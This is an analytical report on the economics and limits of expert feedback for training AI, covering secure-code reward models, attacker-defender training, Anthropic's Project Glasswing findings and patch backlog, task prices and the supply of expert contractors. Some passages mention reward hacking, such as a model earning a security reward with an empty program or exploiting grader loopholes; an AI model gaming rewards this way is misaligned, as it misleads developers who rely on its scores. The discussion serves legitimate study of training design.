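Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, argue that static analysers are poorly suited to RL for other reasons. They are slow when each training step produces thousands of programs, they cover only some languages and types of flaw, and many need complete code that compiles. The researchers replaced the analyser with a small reward model trained on existing collections of labelled code. They wrote each task to invite a particular type of weakness and had the reward model check for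 that type, which is easier than searching for any flaw.

A model rewarded for writing code without vulnerabilities can also earn that reward with an empty program. Earlier training methods often made code safer by making it less useful. Models trained with these methods scored 14% to 54% lower than before on a measure that combines security with whether the code works. Wu and colleagues had 24,000 tasks, too many to write thorough tests for, so they instead rewarded the model for keeping its programs similar in length and structure to the ones it wrote before training. Its combined score rose by about 10%.

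This worked even though the reward model was often wrong. On four test sets, it caught 81% of the vulnerable samples on average, but 41% of its alarms were false. Such errors partly cancel out if they are random, but the reward for similarity could introduce a systematic error. Fixing some flaws requires a different design, and a model that redesigned the program would lose points.

Another approach is to have models attack and defend code. In *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), one group of models changed real applications, sometimes hiding a known type of weakness, and a second group reviewed the changes. The attackers received no reward unless the application still built, passed its tests and did its job. For a vulnerable change, an existing exploit also had to work in an isolated copy. If these conditions were met, the attackers scored more when the defenders missed the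 flaw. Training also included harmless changes, so a defender couldn't succeed by flagging every change.

The defender averaged 64.8% across vulnerable and harmless changes in four applications not used in training. Guessing would score 50%, conventional training on labelled examples gave 59.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.4% without special training. A second model trained to search whole projects found 23 of 172 known flaws, up from 7 without training. These are clear improvements, but the results are still poor if someone needs to rely on the verdict. Both models were small, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the method could do much better with a stronger one.

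In the Sequoia Capital talk, Mercor's Brendan Foody also says that security needs fewer people for grading because attacking and defending agents can supply the scores. He thinks people are needed more to set up realistic and varied environments. That view goes against his interest in selling experts' time, although Mercor also sells the environments. The experiment by Pahwa and colleagues supports him, since no person graded the attempts. But it relied on exploits people had already prepared for each type of weakness, and it counted a change as harmless if the relevant exploit failed.

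### Business rules and design flaws

Attackers and defenders can only score each other if there is a way to tell who won. For memory errors, a tool called a sanitizer can do this by monitoring the program as it runs, because no program should write outside its own memory. No comparable rule forbids an employee's leave from increasing. The payroll department may even use negative bookings to correct mistakes. In that case, the leave function should accept them, and the flaw is that ordinary employees can make them.

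Business logic flaws are the largest category in VulnGym, the collection of known flaws on which Pahwa and colleagues tested their second model. They showed that automatic rewards can cover some flaws of this kind, as 78 of the 186 weaknesses they prepared in one group of applications broke a business rule. But somebody first had to decide what the rules were and how to detect a breach, so the expert's job is similar to writing a rubric, with rules such as "only payroll can add leave".

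Design flaws are harder still because the program does exactly what its designers intended. A website that resets a password for anyone who knows the account holder's date of birth can pass every test in its specification, so an expert has to object to the specification itself. Nong and colleagues also mention a benchmark that used a language model to judge weak encryption, passwords written into code and information leaks because tests couldn't.

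Judging whether a coding agent works securely requires reviewing the actions it took as well as its finished code, because the code may look fine even if some of those actions were insecure. In one study that Nong and colleagues describe, 21% of agents' attempts at setting up software included an insecure action, such as downloading code without checking it for tampering, even though no attacker was involved. The researchers had to label 500 of the agents' actions by hand because they had no existing labels.

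### Confirming the flaws that AI finds

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude Mythos Preview model to find vulnerabilities in widely used software. By May, the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026).

People had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 reported flaws. Six outside security firms did most of the checking, reproducing each flaw and reassessing its severity. The reviewers confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were of high or critical severity. The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but the reviewers lowered its severity rating for 31% of the real ones.

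Maintainers, who look after open-source projects, disagreed with Claude's severity ratings more often. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' for the security company VulnCheck. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe, so they can have upheld at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings. Maintainers may be inclined to play down flaws in their own software, but they also know how people use it. A crash in a test setup may not show whether an attacker could reach the faulty component or whether the project ever promised to resist that kind of attack, but Garrity points out that maintainers can judge both.

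The repair of software vulnerabilities has fallen far behind their discovery. In a message to a security mailing list titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quoted the company's totals for May 22. Anthropic (2026) published new totals on November 2.

| | May 22 | November 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
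| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | 532 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | 2,959 |

The share of flaws patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but Anthropic disclosed more than six new flaws for every patch it learned of. At the same rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years, even if nobody reported any more. That estimate is probably too high, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and maintainers have had little time to patch the most recently reported ones.

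The lag in confirmation is harder to measure. Garrity counted 26,153 findings in September and calculated that fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet, and many of these may not be vulnerabilities. The public ledger that Garrity used also looks incomplete, because it listed 202 fixes when the dashboard reported 421. Still, Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits how many flaws it can disclose. In May, it had another 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity waiting for disclosure. By then it had also sent 1,129 unchecked findings to maintainers who had asked for them directly.

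Outsiders have reason to be cautious about the success rate. Garrity notes that the ledger contained more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones, though withdrawing a report usually takes less time than fixing a flaw, so this doesn't show that most findings are wrong. He also cites the maintainer of curl, a popular data-transfer tool, who received five findings from the model. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability. Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without publishing the details. The company replies that publishing details before a patch is widely installed would help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold them, but the figures remain hard to check.

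Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster. Anthropic reports that customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and that Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down. Much of the delay therefore occurs because the few people who know each project lack time, however large the overall security workforce is.

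AI developers can train a model on a confirmed flaw before it is patched, so the backlog of flaws awaiting confirmation limits training more than the backlog awaiting repair. Agents can shorten the confirmation backlog by reproducing flaws, as they did for Zhang and Chen at $1.67 per label. But agents can't tell from the code alone whether a company's payroll relies on negative bookings, so someone at the company has to tell them.

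## What expert feedback costs

An expert's time is the largest part of the price of expert feedback. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Mercor's Brendan Foody gives the example of a ten-hour task at $150 an hour, which costs Mercor $1,500 before it adds a margin. He says Mercor charges from $50 to $10,000 a task. Foody sells this work, but some of his figures can be checked against financial documents and interviews with other people in the trade.

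### The price of one task

The $1,500 leaves out several costs. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI, follows a Mercor contractor who wrote questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Each task took her several hours and then went to other workers for review. In the Chinese medical project ClinConsensus, review took about a quarter as long as writing. Some work is also unusable. LexRubric, the set of Chinese legal questions, kept 649 of 872, so every three usable questions cost about as much as four.

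The cost of expert feedback also includes the vendor's share. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises leaked financial documents, according to which Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. The table applies these proportions to Foody's example.

| Cost | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 10 hours × $150 | $1,500 |
| Review by other experts | 2.5 hours × $150 | $1,875 |
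| Rejected work | Divide by 3/4 | $2,500 |
| Vendor's share | Divide by 2/3 | $3,750 |

The total is illustrative because the proportions come from different projects. If Foody's ten hours already include review and every task is usable, the price is $2,250, close to the $2,000 he gives as an example of what a customer might pay.

The rejection rate could easily be higher than one in four. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, and that a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4%. Those 138 may not be typical, but if a vendor had to throw away the same share of its tasks, the price in the table would rise to about $6,900.

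The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly reported prices of $200 to $2,000 a task, with $20,000 possible but rare. This range is better evidence than Foody's because a founder who sells tasks gave it and a researcher at a company that trains models confirmed it. If experts earn $150 an hour and the vendor keeps a third of the price, $200 buys 53 minutes of an expert's time and $2,000 buys nearly nine hours. The bottom of Mercor's range, $50, buys 13 minutes, which is hardly enough to read a long legal memo and too little to write a rubric for one as well.

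Chinese prices are similar. 虎嗅网 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of how someone used an application, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a workplace record that includes every step. However, these recordings of work may involve no expert judgement.

Price also depends on whether the vendor can sell the same task to other developers. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. That is roughly what a vendor would need to charge if it could otherwise sell the task to four or five developers. A $500 task and a $2,000 task may therefore contain the same amount of expert work.

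Simulated software costs extra. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Spread over 200 tasks, the website copy would cost $100 a task and the complex product $1,500. Developers can reuse the copies for later models, so the cost per task falls over time.

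Vendors also base their prices on what the customer is willing to pay. Foody describes working out a price from how much a leaderboard position is worth to the customer and how many tasks it would take to reach it. A high price therefore doesn't necessarily mean that experts are scarce.

He says some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, a single customer would be spending $100 million a month, while Mercor's total revenue was running at about $167 million a month in June 2026. Mercor has several large customers, so either such orders are rare or the tasks in them cost much less than $2,000.

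### Why longer tasks cost more to check

When a model fails every attempt at a task, the task may be hard or impossible. One way to find out which is a blind solve, in which another expert attempts the task without seeing the answer. For a five-hour task, this adds $750 at Foody's rate. Foody says some of Mercor's tasks would take a person up to a month. If a month means 160 hours, one blind solve would cost $24,000, more than twice the highest price he quotes, so Mercor is very unlikely to be checking its longest tasks this way.

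Foody expects developers to want tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. A single blind solve would then cost $15,000 or $150,000. Vendors can check parts of a long task separately or rely on software, but they would be more likely to miss errors in how the parts fit together. Prices per task could rise steeply as tasks get longer, even if lawyers' and doctors' hourly rates stayed the same.

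### What experts earn

The most widely quoted hourly rates are maximums. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of advertisements offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who made about as much in an hour as another contractor made in a week.

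AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a better idea of typical offers. The job board calculates the median hourly rate each platform advertises for each field. The figures below are for December 4, 2026, and the last column shows what the highest rate would total over a 2,000-hour working year.

| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Highest, over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
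| Law | $20 | $141 | $282,000 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | $360,000 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | $220,000 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | $360,000 |

The $400 ceiling is nearly three times the highest platform median for law. JudgmentBench valued lawyers' time at roughly $200 an hour, half the ceiling but still more than any platform's median for law. At the low end, $20 an hour comes to $40,000 a year for full-time work, far below what a practising American lawyer would normally expect. The lowest platform median for English-language work in any subject is $12 an hour, which gives a rough idea of general annotation pay.

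Some of these gaps arise because platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents in law, medicine and finance combined, the median rate is $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. A professional's choice of platform can evidently affect their pay more than their choice of profession. The job board doesn't show whether the people who answer the lower-paying advertisements are as good.

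The annual figures are also based on steady work, which contractors often don't get. The woman in the 凤凰网 feature had first seen the job advertised as copywriting starting at $45 an hour. Two days after she started, the project was suspended without warning, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. An employed lawyer is paid through quiet weeks and holidays and usually gets health insurance, so a contractor needs a higher hourly rate to be equally well off.

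Mercor's revenue and reported hours allow a rough estimate of what its contractors actually earn, as opposed to the rates it advertises. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, and Foody says experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter. Because Mercor was growing fast, the second quarter must have brought in more than half of that revenue. If contractors received two-thirds of the quarter's revenue, they averaged between $82 an hour, if the quarter brought in half of the $614 million, and $164, if it brought in all of it. If it brought in 60%, they averaged about $98.

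That is well below the $150 in Foody's example, let alone $400. But the average covers every kind of contractor, so his example may be fair for a lawyer or doctor. The estimate also depends on Foody's own count of hours.

A developer can save money by hiring experts itself. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building an in-house team, partly to avoid vendors' margins. On the $2,250 task, a developer could save at most $750, and it would have to recruit the experts and check their work. The savings may grow. 茄子 reports that Mercor's gross margin rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company expects it to reach 56% by 2030. At that margin, $1,500 of expert time would sell for about $3,400.

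Some of what a developer pays for human feedback goes to computing, so not all of the margin is profit. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. The models help its staff, and experts use them to draft documents and tasks.

### Why costly computing can justify costly tasks

Erdil and colleagues, who also sell tasks, estimate that computing costs $2,400 per task. That covers five training runs of 64 attempts each, at $7.50 per attempt (500,000 tokens at $15 per million).

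The $15 is the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4 in August 2025. Erdil and colleagues use the selling price because chips used for training can't serve paying customers. This overstates the cost if some chips would otherwise be idle. The 64 attempts come from DeepSeek's training of its R1 model. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast. Attempts at the time averaged about 100,000 tokens, and their length was growing about fivefold a year. With 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $480 over the life of a task.

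Cheap tasks can cost more overall than expensive ones when computing costs are high and fewer of the cheap tasks are useful. Suppose that half of the $100 tasks teach the model something useful, compared with 95% of the $2,000 tasks. The full cost of each useful task is the price plus the cost of computing per task, divided by the share of tasks that are useful.

| Computing per task | Full cost per useful $100 task | Full cost per useful $2,000 task |
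|---|---|---|
| $480 | $1,160 | $2,611 |
| $2,400 | $5,000 | $4,632 |

With these numbers, the expensive tasks are better value once computing costs more than about $2,010 per task. The case for them is stronger if good tasks also teach the model more, but weaker if bad tasks are easy to spot in advance.

Eight trial attempts cost $60 and would show whether a task is far too easy or far too hard, so a developer can discard many bad tasks without paying for five full runs. But trial scores may not reveal a faulty grader, because an answer that exploits a loophole can score well while others fail. A developer therefore has more reason to pay experts to make the grading sound than to set the right level of difficulty.

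In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Foody's $2,000 example is at the bottom of that range, and most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were lower. The prediction was roughly right for the more expensive tasks, but there are still cheap ones.

### A training run on 1,800 tasks

Foody also says in the Sequoia Capital talk that Mercor trained GLM 4.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download and modify, on 1,800 tasks like those in APEX-Agents, using about $500,000 of computing. He says the model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%.

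This is a large gain, though the trained model still failed nearly three-quarters of the time. The figures come from Mercor, which sells the tasks, and Foody doesn't explain how the company kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks. He reports that the model also improved on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, and on an earlier Mercor test without simulated offices, which would be surprising if it had only memorised answers. But Mercor didn't compare the result with training on cheaper tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gain required expert work.

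Foody doesn't give the cost of the data, but the prices quoted earlier suggest a range.

| Price per task | Cost of 1,800 tasks | Data's share of data and computing costs |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $360,000 | 42% |
| $2,000 | $3.6 million | 88% |
| $10,000 | $18 million | 97% |

The computing cost only $278 a task, around a ninth of the estimate by Erdil and colleagues. At the illustrative $2,000 a task, the data would cost about seven times as much as the computing. The $278 figure comes from a single run, and GLM 4.7 is probably cheaper to run than Grok 4 was at xAI's selling price.

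At $278 a task, avoiding wasted computing would not by itself justify a price of $2,000. In the invented example, a developer would have to use each task in eight such runs before the expensive tasks became the better buy. Reuse on that scale is plausible, since Mercor is repeating the training with a newer model, Kimi K3, and has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on datasets that it sells to several customers. A company may also have to buy the expensive tasks if cheap ones can't teach a model corporate law at all.

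### What the largest developers spend

For a leading AI developer, by contrast, computing is the larger expense. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on simulated workplaces and tasks, known as RL environments. They compare this with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Anthropic is smaller than OpenAI, but Barber and Denain conclude that spending on computing would still far exceed spending on RL environments.

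Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' report on its stock market listing, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate, the $1 billion a year that Anthropic discussed spending on tasks would be about 6% of its spending on computing, though it may have spent more or less than it discussed. Tasks would be a larger share of its training spending, because much of its computing also serves customers. If half of the computing went to research and training, for example, the share would be about 11%.

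Vendors' revenue also suggests that developers spend much less on expert feedback than on computing. Companies that build general-purpose models paid Mercor roughly $559 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of its revenue, according to The Information. Together, they paid Mercor about 6% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing, though they also buy from other vendors. In January, Kourabi and Patel believed that Surge's annual revenue was close to $1 billion, and they reported that OpenAI spent more on data than its rivals. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of labelling, much of which may not involve experts.

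Even the combined total would be small compared with what the leading developers spend on computing, which is still growing. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on future computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Spending on human data may be growing faster, though. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue nearly quadrupled in ten months, from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026. OpenAI's research computing, by comparison, was due to double in a year. Mercor has probably taken some of this business from rivals, since several developers stopped using Scale AI after Meta invested in it. Its gross revenue also includes what it pays contractors.

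虎嗅网 reports that developers now calculate the return on their data spending, test what happens when they leave a dataset out of training, and stop buying from vendors whose data is messy. These checks make sense even for a company that can easily afford the data, because bad tasks also waste computing and researchers' time.

About three weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing in early 2026 would have paid for another $1 billion of tasks. If a developer of that size can't get enough expert feedback, price is probably not the main reason. But a smaller company that wants to train an open model for corporate law could easily spend several times as much on tasks as on computing.

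## Whether the supply of experts can meet demand

Even a developer with plenty of money will run short of expert feedback if too few people can provide it. The supply depends on how many people have the right knowledge and how many of them are free and willing to sell it.

### What drives demand

Most jobs have hardly any public tests for AI. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the 923 occupations in a US government list. Only 208 had at least one task that came up in five or more benchmark questions. These included 5 of the 7 legal occupations but only 12 of the 89 kinds of healthcare practitioner. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage.

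The map probably exaggerates the gap. Mercor admits that any incomplete list of benchmarks will make coverage look too low, and it left out tests that models have mastered and tests that only ask for an answer or advice. Mercor would also profit from filling the gap. Covering more occupations needn't require more lawyers and doctors. The benchmarks already cover many lawyers' tasks but hardly any of those that legal secretaries and court clerks do, so some of the missing legal tasks need clerks rather than lawyers. Covering more jurisdictions does require more lawyers and doctors, because a German tenancy task, for example, needs someone who knows German tenancy law.

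Longer tasks could raise demand much faster. Foody says some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month, or 150,000 a quarter. A full-time worker works about 500 hours a quarter, so at that volume each extra hour per task would require about 300 more full-time workers.

| Expert time per task | Hours per quarter | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1.5 million | 3,000 |
| 100 hours | 15 million | 30,000 |
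| 1,000 hours | 150 million | 300,000 |

The hours in the first row alone equal 60% of the 2.5 million hours that all of Mercor's experts worked in the second quarter of 2026. Demand won't reach the last row, because at $150 an hour it would cost $7.5 billion a month. Developers would buy fewer tasks as the tasks got longer, and an expert can set up a long task without doing all of it.

A developer's supply of useful tasks also shrinks as its model improves, because under GRPO a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed. If the model passes a task 95% of the time, 66% of groups of eight attempts will be all successes (0.95⁸). One of the people Barber and Denain interviewed suggested moving on at a pass rate of around 70%, when most groups still include both successes and failures but the model would learn more from harder tasks. The easier tasks still have some value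 for companies with weaker models, which is one reason Mercor can sell the same dataset several times.

Finding replacement experts gets harder as the models improve. Foody told the Sequoia Capital audience that people are needed, almost by definition, to measure what a model cannot do. If he is right, a doctor who could write a useful task last year may not be able to write one this year. The profession is as large as before, but fewer of its members can find something the model gets wrong.

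### How many people that is

Mercor's 2.5 million hours equal the work of about 5,000 full-time workers across all the fields it covers, including law, medicine, cooking and osteopathy. The table compares that number with the size of three American professions, as if each had to supply all 5,000 workers. The physician count comes from the National Center for Health Workforce Analysis' *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025), and the others come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Lawyers* and *Information Security Analysts*.

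| Profession | Size | 5,000 full-time workers as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers (2024) | 864,800 jobs | 0.6% |
| Physicians in patient care (2023) | 839,108 people | 0.6% |
| Information security analysts (2025) | 192,900 jobs | 2.6% |

If one in ten members of these professions gave an hour a week, they would supply about 2.47 million hours a quarter, almost exactly what Mercor used in all fields. This estimate leaves out other countries, academics, retired professionals and qualified people who work in other fields. LawFuel's *How Many Lawyers Are in the US?* counts 1,374,720 active lawyers, half a million more than the government's count of lawyers' jobs. Some of the difference may be people who keep a licence while working in another field.

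The supply of experts is tightest in security. The Bureau lists an analyst's duties as including monitoring networks, planning for disasters and helping users with new products, so many of the 192,900 analysts may never review code. The figure also excludes many people who can find flaws in code but have a different job title.

Mercor is only part of the market. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature in The Verge, says there are no good statistics on training data spending but gives rough industry estimates of more than $10 billion a year, mostly from about five companies. If two-thirds of $10 billion went to workers at $100 an hour, it would pay for 67 million hours, or about 33,000 full-time workers. Much of the money goes to work that doesn't require a professional, so the number of experts is probably lower.

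The existing workforce also seems to have time to spare. Mercor paid around 30,000 people in early 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). If that many people worked 2.5 million hours in a quarter, they averaged about 6.4 hours a week each, or less if Mercor had added people by then. Some contractors want only a few hours because they have another job, but others want more work than Mercor can give them.

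Demand for experts, though, has grown much faster than the professions. By Sacra's estimates, Mercor's revenue nearly quadrupled in ten months. If the hours its experts work quadrupled twice at that pace, 5,000 full-time workers would become 80,000 in under two years. The number of active lawyers rose by 1.4% in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* projects 4% more jobs for doctors over a decade, and a new specialist needs four years of medical school and usually another three to nine of training. Foody told Advisor Perspectives that he plans to expand Mercor's workforce "by many orders of magnitude". Even two orders of magnitude would mean 3 million people, more than the total in the table.

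Doctors, security analysts and lawyers are also in demand for work other than training AI. The National Center for Health Workforce Analysis projects that the US will be short of 141,160 full-time physicians in 2038. Security has no equivalent official figure, but the Bureau projects 21% more analyst jobs by 2035, and the careers publisher Vault, in its *industry outlook*, attributes high salaries partly to a shortage of workers. In law, Mehta's *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone* cites a preliminary count of 1,245,200 legal services jobs in July 2026, up 21,700 in a year.

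### What narrows the pool

A developer usually needs a particular kind of lawyer. Suppose it needs tasks on the employment law of one state. New York has 190,015 active lawyers, and the other 49 states and Washington, DC, have about 23,700 each on average. The next three proportions are invented. If 5% of those 23,700 lawyers specialise in employment law, half of the specialists have enough experience, and a quarter of that half are able and willing to do the work, about 150 people are available. If each worked five hours a week, they could produce about 960 ten-hour tasks in three months.

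That is still a dataset of respectable size, since Mercor's training run on GLM 4.7 used 1,800 tasks covering several professions. But a vendor with 150 candidates can't reject many of them, and can rarely assign several lawyers to the same task.

Some medical specialties are very small. Only 662 medical geneticists see patients in the US, compared with 44,512 psychiatrists. By the earlier calculation, one kind of psychiatric rating needed 42 raters to be reliable. If geneticists disagreed as much about some question, a reliable rating would require 6% of them, compared with less than 0.1% of psychiatrists.

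Platform pay is more attractive to some professionals than to others. In law and software, the highest platform median rates are nearly double what the median lawyer ($73 an hour) and security analyst ($62) earn in their regular jobs. In medicine, the highest platform median is $180 an hour, compared with the $133 that the median physician earns. But the median cardiologist earns about $238 an hour, so even the $180 rate would be a pay cut.

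Higher pay can't remove every obstacle. A lawyer who bases a scenario on a real project owes the client confidentiality, and so has to change the facts enough to hide the client's identity while keeping the details that make the task realistic. Some employers forbid outside work altogether. Others may need to check it for conflicts of interest, which is difficult when the lawyer doesn't know who the work is for.

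Contractors usually don't know which AI developer their work is for. Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 of them for The Verge and New York Magazine, reports that managers refer to the developer only as "the client" and to projects by code names. One Mercor agreement lets workers tell others only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models.

The company also has people install software that monitors their computer activity. It says the software records hours accurately and prevents cheating, but a lawyer or doctor could hardly run it on a machine that holds clients' files or patients' records. Moneywise's *'Workers are treated like cattle'* repeats complaints that the surveillance is intrusive. Applicants also do a video interview with an AI and undergo a background check, so a data breach at a vendor could expose a lot about them. A professional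 with a reputation to protect has more reason to worry about that than someone who badly needs work.

The unpredictable hours are another problem, because a surgeon, or a barrister with a hearing in the morning, can't work that way. In one project that Dzieza describes, managers announced that tasks would arrive in half an hour, and workers dropped whatever they were doing to claim some before they ran out. One worker got a contract early on a Sunday evening with an induction 45 minutes later. Another heard for five weeks that a project was about to begin. *Tuesday, 10 March 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Almost Social that excerpts the English version, quotes a worker who asked how long some tasks would last: "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not."

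Some people also dislike the purpose of the work. An Emmy-winning documentary director told one of Dzieza's interviewees that it felt like being handed a shovel to dig his own grave. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, Horgan (2026), a science writer whom Mercor approached, calls the offer a moral dilemma. This dislike doesn't necessarily stop people. AI Productivity quotes a video editor who joked that she was training AI to take her job, but kept doing the work for six months. Still, disliking the purpose gives people who don't need the money another reason to refuse.

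Most of these obstacles affect professionals with a full practice more than those who are out of work. That could seriously hurt training, because someone who practises every day is more likely to know about last month's ruling or a new drug guideline. A large pool of qualified applicants may therefore include few of the experts developers most want.

### Managing experts and checking their work

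The founder who told Barber and Denain that experts aren't hard to find saw the bottleneck as maintaining quality while producing more. Another founder said the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard holds back revenue. A researcher at a smaller AI developer complained that it is hard to find people to oversee the work, keep contractors motivated, and make sure they aren't "just using LLMs".

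That last worry is justified. Dzieza describes a retail specialist hired to write requests that a model would fail to answer correctly. Mercor cut her time for each task from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request they couldn't answer. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written and, if it did, had it reworded.

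Vendors prohibit this, though Foody encourages experts to use models for parts of the work, such as filling a simulated office with emails. He says rubrics are different because if a developer is trying to improve Anthropic's Fable, Fable might get half of the criteria right and half wrong, which is too unreliable for training. A contractor who secretly submits a rubric like that charges the developer an expert's price for something its own model could have written. Hiring more experts on the same terms would not help, because the shortened deadlines are part of what tempts them to do this.

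Fast growth makes supervision harder. The host of the Sequoia Capital talk said that Mercor's annualised revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months. If its workforce doubled too, at least half of the people had been there for less than four months. If reviewing a task takes a quarter as long as writing it, as in the Chinese medical project, review takes up a fifth of all hours worked. That is 500,000 out of 2.5 million hours, or about 1,000 full-time reviewers. The number of reviewers has to double each time the company doubles in size.

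Short projects, some lasting only days, give reviewers and writers little time to learn the work. People who leave after a week take what they learned about the grading standard with them.

The two diagnoses overlap because some of the missing supervisors are themselves experts. A project manager can check deadlines, but only a lawyer can tell whether a rubric states the right rule. Barber and Denain's interviewees also said that good task writers know their field, have long experience with the latest models, and understand how people use these tools in practice. Few tax lawyers have that experience. A developer short of writers needs thousands more professionals, while one short of reviewers might achieve more with a few hundred very good ones kept on for a year.

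### What pay and cancelled projects suggest

The two explanations predict different things, some of which outsiders can partly observe.

| | If writers are scarce | If good supervision is scarce | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the same work | Rises | Stays flat or falls | Falls in workers' accounts, mostly outside law and medicine |
| Workers between projects | Vendors pay to keep them | Vendors let them go | Vendors let them go |
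| Orders | Wait for staff | Get staff quickly, but much of the work is unusable | Signs of both |

Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, the demands grew, the time allowed shrank and the pay fell. One worker's third project was almost identical to her first, except that she also had to make the model fail and earned $8 an hour less. AI Productivity reports that Mercor offered lower hourly pay to people from a project of about 5,000 workers, and justified it with steadier work and longer hours. Buyers could not cut pay like this if they were desperate for these workers.

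Employers who fear they won't be able to rehire good staff usually keep them on through quiet periods, which economists call labour hoarding. Mercor instead stops projects without notice and replaces workers who miss its targets with new recruits, so it evidently expects to find others. A weak job market makes recruiting easier. Dzieza cites figures from Handshake, a careers site for young people that also recruits AI trainers, showing that job postings on the site fell by more than 16% in a year while applications per job rose by 26%.

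However, the people in these accounts are mostly writers, film-makers and other generalists. The accounts show that many educated people lack enough work, but not that there is a surplus of specialists such as medical geneticists. Advertisements offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour suggest that some experts are scarce, but nobody seems to have published a comparison with earlier rates for the same job.

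AITraining.jobs recalculates advertised rates every day, which may eventually make it possible to track pay over time. On December 4, 2026, it listed 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate. For the typical kind of work open to US residents, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst. A severe shortage ought to narrow that gap, since workers would leave the worst payers. But the gap could persist during a shortage, because platforms may be buying different levels of skill under the same heading, and the lowest-paying advertisements may go unanswered. The number of open roles is no better a measure of shortage, because a platform can leave an advertisement up to collect applicants for future projects.

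The supply of experts has at least responded to demand. PYMNTS reports that specialists now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. This suggests that most professionals are not refusing to take part, although "expert" may cover anyone from a graduate to a surgeon.

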